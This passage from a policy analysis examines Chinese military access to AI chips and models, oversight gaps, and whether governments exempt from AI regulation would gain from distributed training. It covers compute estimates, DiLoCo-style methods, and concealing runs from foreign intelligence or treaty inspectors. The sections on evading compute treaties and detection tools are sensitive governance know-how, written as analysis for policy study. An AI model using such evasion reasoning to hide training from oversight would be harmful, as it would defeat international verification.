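Such projects need very little hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to work with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller Qwen model. By the standard estimate of six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, fine-tuning the larger model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their top speed could do that in under a day. The same chips would need about 20 years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP.

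McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories develop China's most capable models, not the government. This is similar to the United States, where the government adapts models that companies have trained. The Chinese army's known training falls far below every compute threshold in force anywhere, and the large runs it benefits from are done by companies that trained their models for other customers too.

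### The shortage of chips

Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the PLA has kept trying to buy them. PLA units and military academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, which draws on Costello's data. Nearly half the requests were for Nvidia's A100 or the A800, a version made for the Chinese market. Costello found that suppliers often hid American chips in servers they described as domestic. C4ADS found universities hiding them in large orders of many products and using their academic status to justify the imports.

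The restrictions have made it harder for the army to obtain computing. WireScreen reports failed tenders, supplier shortages, and buyers turning to shell companies or renting computing as a service. Many tender notices now require domestic technology. But CSET's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) cites reporting that Nvidia's own partners in China supplied organisations linked to the military.

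Nvidia disputes that this matters much. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. After WireScreen's report, an Nvidia spokesman said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, so the quantities in the documents were tiny, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down the purchases, and WireScreen has an obvious interest in stressing their importance.

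The spokesman was right about the scale. If all 540 requests had been for 16 A100s each and had succeeded, the PLA would have obtained 8,640 chips over seven years. At one site, those chips would take about 43 days at full speed to perform 10^25 FLOP, or about four months at a more realistic third of full speed. Many tenders failed, however, and the chips went to separate units. But an army doesn't need a leading model, for which the standard in 2026 is 100,000 chips. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months.

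Civilian developers are short of chips too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on the Chinese AI industry's hardware and software. According to a summary by the Syrian state news agency SANA, *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية*, China still depends on others for the most advanced processors, memory, chip-making equipment and the software that Nvidia's chips run on. The article also mentions a shortage of realistic data, which Chinese researchers see as an obstacle to training drones to recognise their surroundings. SANA also reports that the US Commerce Department announced rules on 16 November requiring overseas data centres to identify the end users when they serve companies from China. The rules close part of the route by which Chinese firms rent computing abroad but do not restrict computing inside China.

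### How well fusion works

Many American politicians and officials treat any Chinese computer, model or AI company as potentially military. The chairmen of the two House committees write that Chinese models come from an industry "developed under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party". The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* claims that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", while the United States would first have to pass a bill. The article also reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026.

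The list is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because Congress defined the category broadly enough that a firm's location in a designated fusion zone can count towards its inclusion. A listing makes it hard for the Pentagon to do business with a company, but it doesn't establish that the company has trained anything for the army. In its latest annual report on China, from December 2025, the Pentagon calls the country's military buildup "historic", according to *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025), but that refers to the armed forces as a whole.

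The strongest specific allegation concerns Zhipu. The House committees report that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have been customers asking about the GLM models, or they may have been arranging access to Zhipu's chips or unreleased models. The meeting dates are not enough to rule out either possibility.

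The procurement data give some support to the sceptics, who think Beijing's ambitions exceed what its bureaucracy can deliver. After nearly two decades of fusion policy, state-owned enterprises still win the most valuable contracts. Beijing has tried for a decade to open army procurement to competition, with what McFaul and colleagues call "mixed success". They find signs of improvement, in that private firms won 61% of the contracts on which they appear as bidders, about the same as the conglomerates' 63%. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders and the figures therefore omit small firms whose bids ranked lower.

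For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul read thousands of the army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found it pursuing AI in every domain of warfare, for uses ranging from decision support to merging data from many sensors. So many requests could mean that the army is adopting AI quickly, or that its units are each buying their own small systems because nobody provides a common one.

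The dispute is easier to settle for models than for chips. The PLA can use any open Chinese model as soon as the developer publishes it, so for models the alarmed view is right, even if the fusion policy is a failure. For chips the sceptics have the better evidence. An army that could take over Alibaba's data centres would hardly need to seek 16 H100s through a tender or ask suppliers for A100 time. The counterargument is that a laboratory's peacetime procurement is weak evidence of what the leadership would do in a crisis, when it could order a company to hand over a whole cluster. China almost certainly has the legal and political means to do that, but there is no public evidence that it has done so for a training run.

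Treating every Chinese organisation as military harms civilian research. Most of the private firms and research institutions in the study of awards are under no American sanctions, and McFaul and colleagues want restrictions based on evidence about each one. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick complained of momentum towards a "sledgehammer approach" that appeals "because it's easy". He and McFaul nevertheless favour tight limits on chips.

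### Oversight when the party is on both sides

The Cyberspace Administration, where Chinese AI models are registered, is also an office of the party's Central Committee, and Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law places all cybersecurity work under the party's leadership. Registration was therefore never an outside check like those that national security exemptions remove in Europe or the United States. If the PLA had to file its models there, one part of the party's apparatus would be informing another, and the public and the courts would be no better able to object.

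The filing would still be useful. The regulator's staff have examined hundreds of Chinese models and would recognize an unusual one, though they mostly test the content of a model's output and do much less testing for dangerous abilities. More important, they are outside the army's chain of command. A general whose project depends on a model has reasons to hide a bad test result that a civilian reviewer doesn't have. This advantage doesn't depend on independent courts or a free press.

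Without such a reviewer, oversight of the army's AI depends on the Central Military Commission, the party's discipline inspectors and, at the top, Xi. The US-China commission's 2026 report concludes that his purges have produced the greatest concentration of military authority in China since Mao, according to Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. Xi can use that authority to demand answers, but he also has to know what to ask. In 2024 the party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption, and one of them, Li Shangfu, had earlier run the department that buys the army's weapons. If bribery could go on for years in the procurement of missiles and aircraft, false reports about a model's reliability could too. The purges may make this worse, since officers who fear for their careers are less likely to report bad news.

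China also has no equivalent of the opposition senators, inspectors general and press lawsuits that sometimes reveal American programmes. Its legislature approves a total defence budget but doesn't question individual programmes.

Foreign researchers use the army's own procurement site to do some of the work that domestic critics would do elsewhere. They can read that a unit in Anhui wants an automated hacking range, which is more than anyone has published about some American programmes. But the notices leave out classified purchases and rarely show whether the supplier delivered. If a company ran a job for the army on its own cluster under an invitation-only contract, nothing would appear at all. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models that are not publicly available, so outsiders have little idea how capable they are.

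The PLA can also stop publishing the notices, and research based on them gives it a reason to. McFaul and colleagues already lacked a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023. American intelligence agencies have other sources, and the House committees put some of their evidence about Chinese AI into a classified annex.

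## Would an exempt state gain anything from distributed training?

A government that wants to train a large model in secret may have to hide it from four audiences: its own regulator, its legislature and public, foreign intelligence services and, if states ever agree to limit training, treaty inspectors. A national security exemption removes the need to hide from the regulator and weakens scrutiny by the legislature and public. It does not affect the other two audiences, so any secrecy an exempt government gains by spreading a training run over several sites must be from foreign intelligence services or treaty inspectors.

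### What the exemption already covers

An exempt state has little reason to distribute training to avoid a regulator. A European defence ministry probably need not notify the Commission of a model for its own analysts, and the NSA need not report a run at all, whether the chips are in one building or ten. The thresholds in the AI Act and the state laws count total computation, so even a developer bound by those laws would not lower its total by adding sites. The condition that depended on location, Order 14110's single-data-centre test for clusters, is no longer in force.

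Legislators keep some access to information about exempt programs, and the US intelligence committees' right to information doesn't depend on how many buildings an activity uses. Each site would need its own construction money, electricity contract and cleared staff, and in the United States each would be in some member of Congress's district, so modest upgrades at several existing bases might not attract less attention in a budget than one new campus costing billions. What the committees learn probably depends much more on how the agency labels the work than on where it puts the chips.

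Domestic law does not stop foreign intelligence services from monitoring a data center, for example by counting its cooling units in satellite photographs. Treaty inspectors would have whatever access the treaty gave them, and a state could not refuse them entry by citing its own statutes. A treaty could contain its own exemption, as the Council of Europe's convention does, but no treaty in force limits the size of a training run.

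### The size of the cluster

How much a state has to hide depends on the size of the run. The number of chips a run needs is the total computation divided by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × seconds)

A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose each chip averages 40% of that speed over a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds) and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. One chip then performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

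| Size of run | Chips needed | Power | Time if Colossus 2 did nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 6 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | Under 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 160,000 | 225 MW | 13 days |

The last column refers to Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated that in mid-2026 it had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and that New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had about 820,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle had more power for computing hardware in November, about 1,037 MW compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2. The biggest run in the table would use less than a quarter of New Carlisle's power.

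Operators rarely give a whole site to one job, but the largest sites have plenty of spare capacity. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

At 30% utilisation, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 214,000 chips and 300 MW. At 40% utilisation with the newer chips assumed earlier for Amazon's government expansion, which each perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and draw 2 kilowatts, it would need about 64,000 chips and 129 MW. In either case, a rich state could build a single complex large enough for the run. American agencies were short of modern chips on classified networks in May 2026, but splitting a run across sites would not have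 given them more chips.

### How one model can train in several places

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their machines without a central authority. Both use the same techniques, but a government would coordinate its own sites, so the experience of large companies is a better guide to its prospects than that of volunteer networks.

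The usual method is data parallelism, in which the sites combine their results after every batch of data and all make the same change to their copies of the model. A long run can involve more than a million such exchanges, so the sites need very fast links. According to Kryś and colleagues, companies trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, although the distances are not public. Nvidia has tested the method on a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

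Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which reports that test, also describes a far larger hypothetical network of 23 data centres across the eastern United States. Each would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together they would have 10 GW of power, and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre would join them in a ring. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and a signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. With enough fibre, the sites could exchange their results in about a quarter of a second. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has tried anything on this scale, but the parts are standard equipment.

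Low-communication training lets sites manage with slower links. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. All the sites start with the same parameters, θ. Each trains alone on its own data for H steps and ends with slightly different parameters, θ_m for site m. The sites then average how far they have moved:

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all M sites of (θ − θ_m)

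A second update rule applies Δ to the shared model, every site takes the result as its new starting point, and the cycle repeats. If H is 500, the sites exchange data only once every 500 steps. Later versions send the parameters in pieces while training continues, and compress what they send.

The sites' models drift apart between exchanges, so averaging their separate changes gives a worse update than calculating one together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss of quality as the result of communicating less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine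 Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over slow links costs about three times as much as training in one place.

A state with a few large sites can link them with fibre and lose almost no training efficiency, whereas one that relies on ordinary connections loses a lot.

### Published runs

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest globally distributed pre-training run so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could join over the internet, and each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Participants exchanged updates every 30 training steps and compressed them by a factor of more than 146. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate used earlier, that took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the AI Act's threshold. On the assumptions used above,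 about 150 H100-class chips at one site could do the same work in 90 days.

The model did fairly well for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on several tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to differences in data and training recipes, but say they did not fully control the comparison. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so these results are little evidence of how the model compares with today's best.

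Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest commercial runs, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. A Google training run is closer to what a state might do, because a single organisation controlled all the machines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and matched the quality of training at one site. But a result from a model that small doesn't show whether the method works for one with a trillion parameters.

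### Power and existing facilities

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus and to spread out training runs only when they cannot get enough power in one place. A lack of power is unlikely to make a state spread out any of the runs in the table. The smallest of the 23 sites in the fibre study has 300 MW to spare, enough on its own for the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One gigawatt of H100s could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

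Governments may still lack power where they want to train. Planners did not choose military bases for their electricity supply, and a small country's grid may have no single site that can take another 225 MW. In the United States, according to Epoch AI, requests to connect 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. Two sites of 112 MW each might get connected sooner. Limited power is probably the best ordinary reason for an exempt state to distribute a run, and it applies to companies too.

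The fibre would be cheap compared with the data centres. At the prices in Epoch AI's study, joining two sites 500 km apart would cost about $40 million, including switches, even with far more capacity than this run needs. At Amazon's announced cost per gigawatt, 225 MW of AI data centre costs about $8.6 billion. Saving money on slower links would make little sense for a state that is short of power, because a threefold penalty, if it took the form of extra chips, would raise the power needs of a 10^26 run from 45 MW to 135 MW.

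A government usually gains little by joining machines it already owns, because a small machine adds little to a big one. If the Energy Department joined El Capitan to Solstice, the machine it plans at Argonne, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12 days instead of two weeks on Solstice alone, before counting any loss from distribution, and El Capitan's weapons work would have to wait.

Distributed training makes more sense when a government has several machines of similar size, none of them sufficient alone. Eight sites with 4,000 H100-class chips each would have the 32,000 chips needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If they wasted a third of the computation, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, the run would take 135 days. That may be acceptable to a government that would otherwise wait years for a new building. But the sites' existing users would lose their machines for more than four months,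 and each site would need engineers who can fix a stalled run at night. The Chinese army, which has bought chips in small lots for separate units, would face these problems in an extreme form.

### Surviving an attack

Unlike most companies, a state may have to plan for war as well as equipment failures. If it trains on a single campus, a missile, a sabotaged substation or a cyberattack could stop the run and, at worst, destroy the chips.

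Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version of low-communication training for unreliable hardware. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central synchroniser collects updates from whichever learners are available and ignores the rest until they return. In simulations where the average chip fails once a year, a single cluster of 150,000 chips spends 88% of its time on useful work. Splitting the same number of chips into eight independent groups raises this to 98%. For 2.4 million chips, the figures are 40% and 80%. The researchers' actual training experiments used thousands of chips.

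If an enemy destroyed one of four equal sites, the other three could continue training at about three-quarters of the speed. The synchroniser would be an obvious target, though a state could presumably keep a spare and restart it from one of the surviving copies.

A state can get much of this benefit more cheaply. It can protect against routine chip failures inside one building, because the groups of chips don't have to be far apart. It can also protect the model by sending regular backups to a vault elsewhere. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and a full backup of a run in progress is several times larger, which is still little data for a government. If the state lost the campus, it would still have the model but not the means to continue training it.

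Distributed training is therefore worthwhile only for a state that expects to keep training during a war, which seems a narrow case. Commanders in a war would need the existing model more urgently than its successor, so a government worried about attack has more reason to spread out the machines that run the model than the machines that train it. It could then train new models on the dispersed machines in quieter times without needing many more buildings.

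### Pooling with allies

Several governments that cannot afford a large cluster alone might build one model together, each using its own data centre. Kryś and colleagues point out that the data need not cross a border, which could help countries cooperate while keeping control of their own information. This appeals to intelligence services, which may be willing to train a shared model on intercepted messages that they would never hand over.

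This protection is limited because, in all the methods described above, every site holds a complete copy of the model, and a model can reproduce passages from its training data. One partner's analysts could therefore extract fragments of another partner's secrets without seeing the files. A government that left the project would keep its copy, and the others could not remove what they had contributed to it. The partners would have to trust each other about as much as if they had shared the documents, or keep the most sensitive files out of the joint run.

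Pooling also adds overseers, since a parliamentary committee in any participating country might ask about the project. A partner that had chosen to apply the Council of Europe's convention to its intelligence service would need documentation that the others might not want to write. Governments that mainly want to avoid scrutiny therefore have reason not to involve allies. But pooling may be the best argument for distributed training if a government mainly wants a capable model, because the alternatives are to rent from an American company or to put all the machines in one partner's territory and depend on its goodwill.

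### Visibility abroad

Outsiders are quite good at finding large data centres. Epoch AI uses company announcements, permits, satellite photographs and sometimes drone or thermal images, and thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered about 44% of the world's AI computing, at 86 sites, in September 2026. Epoch AI has even estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A foreign intelligence service has better satellites, as well as intercepted communications and informants.

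Epoch AI concedes that sites below 100 MW are harder to find, but this gives a state only limited reason to divide a training run. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 4.5 MW, which one unremarkable building can supply, so dividing it would not make it noticeably less visible. Dividing the 225 MW run in two would leave both halves above 100 MW. Dividing it further might make each building less conspicuous, but the state would still have to buy 160,000 chips from somebody and hire people who know how to use them. Each additional site also gives a foreign service more guards and technicians to recruit and another network link to tap.

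Training in a large data center that foreign governments already know about is a simpler way to keep them uncertain than distributed training. A 225 MW run would use about a sixth of the capacity Amazon plans to add for the US government, and its power use would not clearly reveal it. Foreign intelligence services would know roughly what the United States was able to train without knowing which models it had trained.

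Distributed training could help more if the state wanted to conceal that it had any large AI capacity. That would be an unusual aim for the United States or China, whose rivals assume they have it. It might appeal to a smaller state under sanctions, but such a state would also have the most trouble buying the chips.

### More copies to guard

Keeping copies of the model at several sites makes theft easier, which weighs against all of these reasons. Whoever steals the parameters of a finished model gets most of what the training run produced, and a thief will pick the least protected site. A government that trained at eight sites would have to protect all eight to the standard it would otherwise need at one, with cleared staff, physical barriers and monitoring at each. It would also have to encrypt the traffic between them. Low-communication training reduces that traffic, but it would still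 need protection because the updates carry information about the model and its data.

A theft deprives a commercial developer of an advantage, but it might also expose the sources of an intelligence agency that trained on its own reports. Distribution is therefore less attractive for models that agencies train on secret material, which national security exemptions affect most, than for a general model trained on public text. An agency could do the general training across several sites and then fine-tune on secrets at one, since fine-tuning takes so little computation that no state would need to split it.

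### A problem of private actors, or of treaties

Most writing on distributed training concerns private developers. Epoch AI, for example, warns that rules which depend on watching large data centres would miss models that volunteers train over the internet. A company above a compute threshold might split a run among cloud providers to escape its legal duties, and a small developer may be unable to afford a large cluster. A well-funded exempt government has no such duties to escape and can afford the cluster.

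Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, from March 2025, argued that even private decentralised training was not yet a problem. The researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, though training across several small data centres might work. Covenant-72B has since supported the second claim, because its participants used data-centre chips, and it does not contradict the first. Epoch AI found that decentralised runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, because volunteer networks will struggle to gather enough chips.

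Getting chips is less of an obstacle for a government, which can buy them. But a government that can buy 160,000 chips can usually also build a site to house them. States that can acquire the hardware but cannot build, power or defend one large site have the most to gain from distributed training.

A treaty would change this reasoning, because it would bind the state itself. If the major powers agreed not to train models above some amount of computation and let inspectors visit large data centres, a government that wanted to cheat would have a reason to avoid large sites, much like a private developer under a domestic law. A threefold penalty might not deter it. Even on the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the penalty amounts to about a year's delay, and a state running a year late would still be ahead if its rivals were complying. Better methods for training over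 slow links would reduce the delay.

Ansari includes distributed training among the main threats to controls on computing, and finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. For example, chips that could count and report their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread. Software that recognises AI training from power, network and chip readings has reached 95% accuracy on machines whose owners cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to mislead it.

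This view is right about the direction of change, but it assumes a strict treaty. Barnett expects states to resist inspections of military data centres. If the treaty allowed them to, a cheating government could do all the training at one closed base and would have no reason to build several. Hidden sites would be useful only if the treaty opened military sites to inspection. Even then, the government would need at least as many chips as before, and many more if the links between sites were slow. It would have to buy them all from the few companies that can make them. A treaty that tracked chips from the factory would depend less on finding buildings, but Ansari warns that chip production may spread to more companies before the tracking technology is ready.
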